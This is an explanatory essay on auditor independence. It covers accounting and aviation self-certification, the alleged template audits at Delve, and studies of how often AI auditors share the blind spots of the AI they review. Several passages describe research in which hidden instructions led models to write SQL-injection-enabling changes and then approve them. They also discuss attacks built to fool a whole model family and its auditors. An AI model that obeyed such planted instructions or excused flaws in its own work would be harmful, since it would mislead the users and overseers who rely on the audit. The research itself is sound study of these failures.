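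Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing were more likely to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts. These companies also made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can use to move profit from one year to another. Both findings suggest that auditors were letting well-paying clients distort their reported profits.

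DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied whether auditors of companies in financial trouble had warned that the companies might fail. They found no sign that auditors who earned more from consulting were less willing to give the warning. Reynolds and Francis had found much the same about large clients.

Both results could be right. If a company collapses and its auditor gave no warning, everybody can see that, and lawsuits may follow. An accounting estimate is a matter of judgement, so an auditor can give in to the company on it with little risk. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may also differ from others in ways that affect their accruals. Some later studies found that the link with accruals weakened or disappeared under different measures.

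If security auditors behave the same way, a vendor with other products to sell would seldom hide a critical flaw that anyone could exploit immediately. It would be more likely to compromise on a severity rating or on whether to count a weakness as an accepted risk.

### Boeing's own employees certify the 737 MAX

The closest precedent for a self-audit is the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety rules for aircraft, but it lets selected employees of the manufacturer check much of a design on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers.

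The FAA had decent reasons to delegate certification work to Boeing. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more staff to do all the work itself.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

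Boeing already had evidence of the danger. According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency, which in DeAngelo's terms was a failure to report a flaw rather than a failure to find it.

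Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA worked under commercial pressure. Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. In an internal 2016 survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

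The Boeing case is evidence against the argument that a vendor with a large business at stake will audit itself honestly. Boeing had sales of about $100 billion in 2018, and it could not have kept a crash secret. But the people who stayed silent were working under deadlines and managers, not calculating the company's expected losses, and most of them probably didn't believe the aircraft would crash. A model of incentives that treats a company as one careful decision-maker omits these individual pressures and beliefs.

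An AI vendor that audits its own model is under similar pressure to release on time. Boeing at least had to satisfy the FAA's rules, and the FAA could have refused to approve the aircraft, whereas OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra by its own rules.

### What carries over to software security

The evidence from Gujarat and from the garages applies best to audits that a company buys to show to others, such as a SOC 2 report. The company wants to pass, and much of the harm from a false pass falls on other people, such as employees whose bank details leak from a payroll service. The evidence applies much less to a scan that a company runs for its own engineers, because an attack would hurt the company too, so it has good reason to want accurate results.

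In Gujarat, a very low price was a useful warning, because an auditor who charged less than the cost of measuring pollution probably hadn't measured it. Price is becoming a less useful warning for software buyers, because an AI can search a program thoroughly for a few dollars. A $200 audit may be genuine, or it may involve no real checking, as is alleged in the case of the compliance start-up Delve.

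Figures that cluster just below a limit could still reveal a dishonest auditor. Security auditors often score flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10, where "high" starts at 7.0. If an auditor's reports contained a great many scores of 6.9, a buyer should be as suspicious as the researchers were of the readings in Gujarat. This method can't detect flaws that the auditor leaves out.

Back-checks also reveal less about software than about pollution. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, and their readings were a good estimate of the true levels. A second examination of a program can prove that the first missed a flaw, but if it finds nothing, both may have missed the same flaw.

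Suppose an auditor files false reports on 15 clients, and back-checkers examine a random 20 percent of all audits. If every back-check exposes a false report, as is nearly true for pollution, the auditor has a 96 percent chance of being caught at least once. If a back-check finds a hidden software flaw only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to 60 percent. If investigators can prove that the auditor knew about the flaw in only half of those cases, the chance falls to 37 percent. Security back-checks would have to be more frequent or more thorough than Gujarat's to deter auditors as much.

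Errors that remain after an audit reform do more harm in security than in pollution control, because an attacker needs to find only one. Pollution does harm roughly in proportion to its amount, so Gujarat benefited a great deal from a reform that left some false reports in place. If a reform of security audits exposed 80 percent of hidden flaws, attackers would look for the other 20 percent, and the number of break-ins could fall by much less than 80 percent.

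Audited companies also adapt to the tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. After the scandal broke in 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency added random tests that it kept secret and changed over time. An official told Newsweek that the agency wanted carmakers to know about the tests "but not what they are". Security auditors need unpredictable tests even more, because a company that knows exactly which attacks an AI scanner will try can block only those.

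Competition may matter less for ordinary security audits than the Chilean figures suggest. Companies can already choose among many penetration testers and accounting firms, so a few more AI-based sellers may make little difference, as in New York. Outside testing of the most advanced AI models is more like a Chilean town with a single inspection station, because only a few organisations do it. If new testers enter that market and vendors can choose among them, testers could quickly become more lenient.

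Gujarat's plants also cleaned up because the pollution board read the reports and could cut off their electricity. A software company that fails an audit often faces no regulator with that kind of authority. It can usually keep the report private, choose which problems to fix and hire a different auditor the next year.

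## What did the Delve case show about cheap automated audits?

Delve, an American start-up that sells automated compliance, denies allegations that hundreds of companies received security audits that nobody properly carried out, even though a separate audit firm signed the reports. The case is mainly a warning about who prepares an audit and who chooses the auditor, and it provides very little evidence about how well AI can audit.

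Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which quickly reached a $300 million valuation, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve joined Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches start-ups. Software companies came to Delve when they needed a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate to win larger customers. Delve promised that AI would help them get these in days instead of months.

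### The leaked reports

In December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers were told by email that the company had left a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports open to the public. Three months later, one of those customers published an anonymous analysis of the leak on the newsletter site Substack. In the post, *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without checking.

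The leak included 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. One stock sentence about scanning devices appears in 493 of them, and 492 share a grammatical mistake. This repetition is fairly weak evidence, because companies often borrow wording to describe ordinary security measures.

The repetition in the part of the report that auditors are supposed to write is harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2 reports, which cover a period of operation. All 259 stated, with the same word missing, that the auditor couldn't test the company's response to security incidents because there had been none. They also all stated that the company had lost no customers and made no significant changes to key staff. Even if each company independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping every customer, the chance that all 259 would do so is about one in 600,000.

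More damaging still, some clients' drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and verdict before the clients had supplied a description of their company, a network diagram or a signature. When somebody entered "g" as a company's name, apparently to test the system, it produced an auditor's report on "g". IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related allegation that some conclusions existed before the period under audit had ended.

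### Delve's denial

In Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company disputes nearly all of this. The two accounts differ most over what the auditors did:

| Part of the audit | Who normally does it | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and evidence | The client | Delve supplied fake evidence for clients to accept | Delve supplied templates for clients to revise |
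| Description of the system | The client | Delve's template, with a few details added | A draft for the client to edit |
| Tests and results | The auditor | Delve wrote them in advance | Licensed auditors tested independently |
| Final opinion | The auditor | Delve wrote it and the auditor signed | The auditor alone issued it |

Delve argues that reports naturally overlap because clients adopt the same controls from the same standards. That reasonably explains similar lists of controls, and perhaps similar tests. It doesn't explain identical results, because an auditor has to look at a client's own records to learn whether that client lost a customer. Delve's response also doesn't explain why drafts contained conclusions before clients had described their systems.

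Those conclusions could have been placeholders that auditors revised after testing. DeepDelver compared the draft and final audit reports for Ziina, a payments company, and found that the auditor had added only a digital signature. An investigator would need the auditors' working papers to find out whether they tested anything between the two versions.

Kaushik later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and offered them free re-audits and penetration tests. Delve also removed some audit firms from its network and halted all automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik said an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen data and started a smear campaign. If so, that is a reason to be wary of DeepDelver's motives. But Kaushik also described the stolen spreadsheet as Delve's own, which makes it hard to dismiss the leak as a forgery.

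### What happened to Delve

Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said in a statement that it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, Hills reported on the news site Villpress. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve, deleted posts about the deal and later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Inc. named the software companies Wispr Flow and 11x among the customers moving to rivals. Investors and customers can leave over lost confidence alone, so their decisions don't establish that Delve committed fraud.

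Delve was also sued over a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance reference site, links the breach to an attack on LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. According to a Business Insider report reposted by CorrMag, the suit also names LiteLLM's maker, Berrie AI, whose compliance Delve had reportedly certified.

The complaint cites the whistleblower's account of Delve, so it doesn't independently confirm that account. Even if Berrie's audit was worthless, a court might ask whether a proper one would have prevented the breach. Another of the Mercor suits leaves Delve out and blames only Mercor.

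A formal finding against Delve or its auditors would have to come from a court, a regulator or one of the state boards that license accountants. The AICPA has said it is looking into anonymous allegations about one compliance vendor. It can discipline its members but can't take away their licences.

### How a signed audit can be empty

A separate firm's signature doesn't protect buyers much if another company has already done the auditor's job. In an arrangement like the one alleged at Delve, this happens in stages:

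1. The platform sells a package that includes the audit, with a low price and an early delivery date. The auditor has little time to investigate, whatever the client's risks turn out to be.
2. The platform supplies the evidence. DeepDelver describes ready-made board minutes, ten standard risks and three simulated security incidents, all of which a client could accept with a few clicks. An auditor who reads only these documents learns about the platform's templates and almost nothing about the client.
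3. The platform drafts the report, including the tests and a favourable conclusion. An auditor who agrees only has to sign, while one who disagrees has to do a great deal of unpaid work.
4. The platform sends the client to an auditor who depends on it for business, and the auditor signs.

The last stage reverses DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with many clients can risk losing one by being honest. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $500 a year from each of 200 clients. If one client threatens to leave over a bad report, the auditor risks losing only $500 a year. But if one platform referred all 200, a bad report on any of them could cost the auditor $100,000 a year. The platform has good reason to punish bad reports, because it sells speed and certainty. Delve told DeepDelver's company that it had never failed an audit.

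DeepDelver estimates that over 99 percent of Delve's recent clients went to one of two audit firms. Delve says clients were free to choose their own auditor. Neither account shows how much of the two firms' income came from Delve, which would determine Delve's power over them.

Contracts can weaken the auditor further. Journal of Accountancy warns accountants about platforms that set the deadline, claim a right to sit in on the auditor's talks with the client, or forbid the auditor to disparage them. A non-disparagement clause might prevent the auditor from telling the client that the platform's evidence was useless.

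None of this requires AI. DeepDelver says Delve's product contains practically no AI, while Kaushik points to more than 600 automated tests and an AI tool that answered 70 percent of a customer's security questionnaire. The central accusation isn't that a model misjudged the evidence. A good model with access to the clients' systems might even have helped, for example by detecting that some laptops at DeepDelver's company had no disk encryption.

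Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Delve also had no frontier model of its own to protect. But an AI vendor could gain similar power over an audit if its model wrote a client's code, scanned it and drafted the report, and the vendor then recommended the accountant who signed the report.

### Why buyers didn't notice

The price gave DeepDelver's company reason to be suspicious when it signed up. Delve first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped to $6,000 when the company threatened to choose a competitor. The lower price also included ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would be $30 an hour, compared with the $625 an hour that Trail of Bits charged Arbitrum. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

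The company's own customers had less information, because they saw the report but not its price. The economist George Akerlof described the danger in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with second-hand cars as his main example. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, or "lemon", will pay only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars won't sell for that little. The average car on the market then gets worse, buyers offer even less, and more owners of good cars stop selling.

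Something similar can happen with audits. Suppose a careful audit costs $20,000 and a template costs $5,000. Customers would pay a software company $40,000 more if they knew its audit was careful, and nothing more for a template. If they can't tell the two apart, they pay according to the share of reports that are careful:

| Share of careful audits | Extra that customers pay | Company's gain from a careful audit | Company's gain from a template |
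|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| 25% | $10,000 | −$10,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $4,000 | −$16,000 | −$1,000 |

The template always leaves a company $15,000 better off than a careful audit, so companies keep switching to it until customers no longer pay extra for any report. This leaves everybody worse off, because a careful audit that customers could recognise would have created $20,000 of value. The market for audits can also get worse faster than the market for second-hand cars, because a company can save money by buying a worse audit next year, while the owner of a good car can't save money by turning it into a lemon.

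Akerlof thought that licences and brand names could help buyers recognise quality. A SOC 2 report needs a licensed accountant's signature, but a careless report carries the same kind of signature as a careful one. The AICPA also restricts who may read the reports, so a customer might see only one from Delve and not know that hundreds of others used the same words.

DeepDelver found that quite a few large corporate customers ticked a box without reading the report. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals while it struggled to respond. Buyers could therefore uncover problems by asking for the work behind the report, but many didn't think it was worth the trouble.

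DeepDelver's company was also partly to blame. It knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it didn't have time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when Delve's AI tool repeated their claims to a customer. A company that mainly wants to close a sale may be happy with a poor audit, as long as its customers accept it.

### The accountants respond

Accountants described the problem before DeepDelver did. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group warned about platforms that promised reports within weeks or even hours. Some of these platforms had built networks of small accounting firms to sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from such a source would be "all exactly the same", apart from the client's logo.

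Working-group members have a commercial reason to complain about cheap competitors, because they lose business to them, but the leaked reports later closely matched O'Brien's description. The group's chair, Sean Linton, also said that mid-sized accounting firms faced intense pressure on fees. Akerlof's theory predicts this pressure, although better tools would also push fees down.

In April 2026 the AICPA's ethics staff published guidance titled *Business arrangements with SOC tool providers*. That month Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, said in an interview for the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that the biggest problem was vendors that allegedly promised clean opinions and drafted boilerplate reports for accountants who had done none of the work. She also said that most accounting firms use technology appropriately. Delve's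 leaked files don't show whether that is true, because they came from a single platform.

The AICPA then changed its advice to peer reviewers, the accountants who periodically inspect other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy, reading one SOC 2 file often isn't enough to reveal a template. If a firm seems to finish its audits too quickly, reviewers may now compare several files, often about five, from different partners. If the audits are identical, reviewers will probably rate them "nonconforming", and the firm may have to let an outsider review its completed work. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers before they inspected firms that do SOC 2 work.

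Comparing five reports should easily expose a firm that gives every client the same one. It is less likely to catch a firm that uses a template for only a fifth of its clients, because a random sample of five would include two or more templated reports only about 26 percent of the time. Peer review also covers only accounting firms, so it can't discipline the platforms or people who sign reports without a licence.

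The AICPA is considering a "SOC Quality Center", whose badge could help customers recognise careful firms. This would address Akerlof's problem directly, as long as careless firms couldn't get the badge.

Platforms could also easily adapt by using a language model to reword each report so that no two looked alike. Reviewers would then have to check whether the auditor had examined any evidence.

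## Does an AI auditor miss the same flaws as the AI it audits?

An AI auditor often misses the same flaws as the AI it audits. Using another company's model usually reduces the overlap, but much of it remains. Most measurements come from quizzes and ordinary programming, so the size of the overlap for security flaws is still largely unknown.

At Delve, the auditors allegedly examined almost nothing, but even an honest auditor that reads every line can miss a flaw if it has the same blind spot as whoever wrote the code. A common-mode miss is a flaw that the auditor and auditee both overlook for the same reason. For example, a model may write a payroll program that reserves too little memory for very large inputs because much of the code it learned from has that mistake. A second copy of the model may then read the program and find nothing unusual.

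### How much a second look is worth

The value of an audit depends on how often the auditor fails at the same time as the auditee. Let *A* equal 1 if the auditee misses a given flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B* be the same for the auditor. If each misses a share *p* of flaws, *A* and *B* both have a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Their product *AB* equals 1 only when both miss, so its mean is the chance that both miss. The covariance of *A* and *B* is the mean of *AB* minus *p*², and their correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives:

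Chance that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The auditor therefore catches a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*) of the flaws that the auditee missed. If each misses 10 percent of flaws, the results are:

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Flaws that both miss | Share of the auditee's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
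| 1 (identical misses) | 10.0% | 0% |

Adding more auditors helps less than their number suggests. The average of *n* auditors' results has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which is the variance that a smaller number of independent auditors would have:

Effective number of auditors = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand auditors are no more reliable than two independent ones. The formula describes how reliable an average or a majority vote is. In a security audit, one auditor who finds the flaw may be enough, so the formula is only a rough guide to how many flaws a panel would miss.

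### Models often make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

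Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who hires one company's best model to check another's may therefore get a less independent audit than expected. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't show how often that happened, so they aren't values of *ρ*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families (a family is one developer's related models) judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent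 of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product labels. The correlation between pairs of judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Together, the 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on factual claims, using two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to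 8.9 percent.

The models' individual error rates help to explain this. If auditee and auditor miss different shares of flaws, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes:

Chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose an AI misses 10 percent of flaws, and an equally good auditor from the same model family also audits the code. If the correlation between their misses is 0.36, both will miss 4.2 percent of flaws. With an equally good auditor from another family and a correlation of 0.26, that figure falls to 3.3 percent. But if the auditor from the other family misses 20 percent of flaws, the figure rises to 5.1 percent, and the buyer would be better off with the auditor from the same family.

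None of these four studies tested security review, or even code.

### Reviewing each other's code

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, came closer to an audit by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model together found 56.7 percent.

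The mixed pair's advantage may have come from ability rather than independence. Song couldn't show that the pair did better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, and a cheap model from another company did no better than the writer's own.

Two reviews by the same model also differed a good deal. Both found 52 percent of the errors that either one found, compared with 37 to 46 percent for reviews by two different models. Much of the apparent difference between companies may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) warns about this in its own results. It reports that models from two families reviewed the same code and each found flaws that the other missed. But it includes no repeat runs of either family under the same conditions, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the change of family.

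A model's reluctance to call a flaw serious can also look like a blind spot. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a small Claude model write short programs, then kept 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. Over eight readings, an OpenAI model blocked 30 percent of these defective programs, while a stronger Claude model blocked under 4 percent. Taken alone, this result suggests that Claude models miss nearly all of the mistakes other Claude models make.

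But the OpenAI model also blocked 16 percent of correct programs, compared with 3 percent for Claude. When Dong counted every finding, however minor, the ranking reversed, with Claude flagging 59 percent of the defective programs and the OpenAI model 35 percent. Claude had apparently found something in many of them but didn't rate it serious enough to block the program. The models' settings also differed. Claude gave almost the same answer each time, so it gained little from eight attempts.

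Self-review may help less when the model worked carefully the first time. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own drafts helped OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, but not Claude Opus 4.7. Claude had spent more than twice as long on each task, so it may already have caught most of the errors it could find.

Some flaws are hard for every model. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 sequences of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the agent's earlier work. All ten agents failed the same 16 percent of sequences on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of sequences failed by all ten would have been less than one. The agents came from several companies, so the difficulty of the sequences explains this overlap at least as well as shared components do.

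Models were also poor at reviewing code in this study. Only 53 percent of their judgments about whether code worked were correct. Outside checks helped more. When the researchers told an agent that its work had failed a hidden test and let it try one repair, the average share of sequences completed rose from 51 to 59 percent.

An AI's misses seem less correlated with human reviewers' misses than with another AI's. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a test on real bugs, half of which people had caught before the code went into the main program. The best AI agent found 71.9 percent of all the bugs, and people and the agent together found 82.1 percent. They would have found 86 percent if their misses had been independent, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.17, less than half of Kohli's average for pairs of models. The true correlation is probably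 higher, because the test left out bugs that nobody has found.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

An auditor may also notice a flaw and excuse it. Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own work too favourably, is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports an experiment that tried to control for such differences in quality. Each family's answers received more support from a judge in the same family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A difference of this size could easily change the result of a close comparison between two vendors' products, but would seldom hide an obvious flaw.

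In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, and some of the tests involved security flaws. They hid instructions in existing code that led models to write dangerous changes, such as ones that allowed SQL injection, and then asked the same models whether to approve the changes. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a dangerous change when asked later in the conversation where they wrote it as when asked in a new one. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference.

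A vendor can therefore remove much of this bias by starting every audit in a new conversation, which costs almost nothing. Buyers should ask whether it does so, because a coding agent that checks its work before finishing a task usually does this in the conversation where it wrote the code. A vendor's published test results may not reveal the bias, because tests of AI reviewers commonly use code written by somebody else. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker, and often absent, when models judged such code.

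*Structured but Fragile* (2026) found that four models did not, on average, prefer network-defence plans labelled with their own names. This offers limited reassurance because the researchers changed only the labels, and Khullar and colleagues had already found that labels matter little.

### Can a model find its own security flaws?

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a model can find security flaws in its own code. Blain and Noiseux had five models write programs and used a mathematical solver to prove that 90 of them contained flaws an attacker could trigger. They then asked the models to review 89 of those programs for security, with each model reviewing its own. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79 percent) as vulnerable. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught only 12 of 18.

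This is a surprisingly good result for models that wrote the flaws themselves. *SPLASH* (2026) suggests this is because a capable model already knows enough to recognise a flaw but doesn't apply that knowledge while writing code. A separate request for a security review prompts the model to use it. If this is right, an audit by the same model can be worth paying for, even though no other person or model has reviewed the code.

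The test doesn't show how many of the 19 missed flaws were common-mode misses, because no other company's model reviewed the same programs. The models were also older than those vendors now sell for security work. Blain and Noiseux run a company that develops the software used for the proofs.

Six conventional scanning tools together caught only 2 of the 90 proven flaws. These tools shared no AI model with the code's authors, so an auditor can be entirely separate and still miss nearly all the flaws. The comparison somewhat understates the tools' ability, since the proven flaws were mostly of a kind that the solver is good at finding and the tools aren't. But it shows why a buyer needs to know an auditor's detection rate as well as its independence.

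Khullar and colleagues tested models on security flaws in code, as did Blain and Noiseux. Neither group measured how often two companies' models miss the same flaw, which a buyer would need to know when choosing an outside model.

### Three grades of independence

A shared model is only one way for an auditor to depend on an auditee. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose giving every audit of an AI agent three separate grades, each from 0 to 3:

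| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What components does it share with the auditee? | Who could alter the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee | The same model and version, tools and hosting | The AI under audit, which supplies its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The company that runs the AI or its provider |
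| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service, with a different vendor's model and tools | The provider, but only by inventing records before signing them |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced it |

Evidence at the top grade is "attested", meaning that secure hardware has produced a record with proof of which program created it. Attested evidence can still be incomplete. If a log stops at midday, the hardware can prove that nobody altered the log, but not what happened in the afternoon.

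The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this the weakest-link rule. They justify it by imagining a company that wants a pass it doesn't deserve. The company needs only one weakness: an auditor it controls, an auditing model that misses what its own model misses, or evidence it can rewrite. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the auditee's model and relies on the auditee's own account. If a vendor won't disclose what its model has in common with the auditor's, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

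There is some evidence that the sources a check relies on should be graded separately. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites an experiment in which several models voted on risky proposals. They approved 63 percent when they all read the same evidence and 23 percent when the check used independent sources.

An auditor can reach the top grade for components by using several vendors' models, or by using ordinary software whose checks anyone can repeat. Such software doesn't share a model's blind spots, but it finds only what its programmers wrote it to find. In another of Dong's experiments, a fixed check flagged all 49 scientific reports that contradicted their own data. It flagged none of the 25 reports in which the same false number appeared throughout, while an AI auditor caught 23.

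### An outside firm or a different model?

Ghanem and Al-Bander used their grades to compare audits of an imaginary AI agent that checks a company's invoices. They calculated the chance that an audit exposes a fault the agent missed:

Chance of exposure = (chance of catching the fault) × (chance of reporting it) × (1 if the evidence could show it, otherwise 0)

They considered four kinds of fault, including a duplicate invoice and a hidden instruction that makes the agent ignore a suspicious one. An audit's worst-case detection is its result for the kind it handles worst. Two of the audits they compared were:

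| | Outside firm using the auditee's model | Internal team using a different model and attested records |
|---|---|---|
| Grades for control, components and evidence | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Overall grade | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of catching the hardest fault | 9.9% | 85.9% |
| Chance of reporting it | 90% | 60% |
| Worst-case detection | 8.9% | 51.6% |

On these figures, the internal team does nearly six times as well as the outside firm. It would have to hide about nine in ten of its findings to do as badly.

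All of this follows from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, and they warn against using the percentages as detection rates for any real system. In one of their variations, the internal team's figure drops to 30.6 percent. The ranking depends most on the assumption that 90 percent of a same-model auditor's misses are common-mode, which implies a correlation of about 0.89.

The measured correlations within families are much lower. With Gorbett and colleagues' figures of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, the outside firm would detect about 52 percent of the hardest faults and the internal team 40 percent. With the *SynthAVE* figures of 0.53 and 0.34, the outside firm would detect 38 percent and the internal team 36 percent. The outside firm does better in both cases because it is more likely to report what it finds.

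These substitutions probably make the outside firm look better than it is. They use correlations between different models in a family, and two copies of one model should fail together more often. An attacker may also design a hidden instruction to fool a particular model, and it would probably fool the auditor's copy too. For such attacks, 0.89 may not be far off. For ordinary mistakes in code it looks much too high, since Blain and Noiseux's models caught 79 percent of their own proven flaws, not the roughly 10 percent that 0.89 would imply.

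A buyer who mainly fears attacks on the AI itself should therefore care most about having a different model do the audit. For ordinary coding flaws, it may matter more whether the auditor is free to report them. The overall grade doesn't show these two things separately, which is a good reason to publish all three grades.

### Would more auditors find the rest?

Ghanem and Al-Bander's model suggests that a buyer who runs many cheap scans will soon stop benefiting from extra ones. They assume that some flaws fool every auditor with the same components, so adding auditors can't reduce the share of missed flaws below a certain floor. If each auditor misses 10 percent of flaws, they calculate a floor of 4.6 percent, using a correlation of 0.44 derived from Kohli's finding that nine models amounted to roughly two independent votes.

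Taiko Toeda, a researcher who replicated their calculations, objected that the correlation between pairs of auditors can't establish a floor. Flaws may just vary in difficulty, with even the hardest having some chance of discovery. Both explanations fit the same results for one and two auditors, but they differ for larger panels:

| Number of auditors | Flaws that all miss, if there is a floor | Flaws that all miss, if only difficulty varies |
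|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the objection. They now describe 4.6 percent as the highest floor the data allow, not as an estimate. They maintain that there will be some floor if certain flaws defeat every auditor with the same components, as a hidden instruction that works on a whole model family would. To measure it, researchers would have to test panels of at least three auditors.

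Kohli's panel of nine models allows a rough check. Each model was wrong on about 32 percent of the items, with an average correlation of 0.39, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1 percent. If a floor explained the whole correlation, that last figure should have been about 16 percent. If only difficulty varied, in the way Toeda's example assumes, it should have been about 5 percent.

This supports Toeda's explanation when the questions are ordinary and the models come from different companies, but it leaves open whether the explanation holds for nine copies of one model or for attacks designed to fool that model.

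Even without a floor, extra scans have the drawback of raising more false alarms. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three groups of models, the pooled readings blocked 48 percent of the defective programs but also 36 percent of the correct ones.

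## Who checks what AI companies say about their own systems?

AI companies mostly check their own claims. Outsiders also test the most advanced models, but often for only a few days, and the company decides what they can see. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra is a good example because OpenAI published a lot about how it reached the rating and which outsiders took part.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

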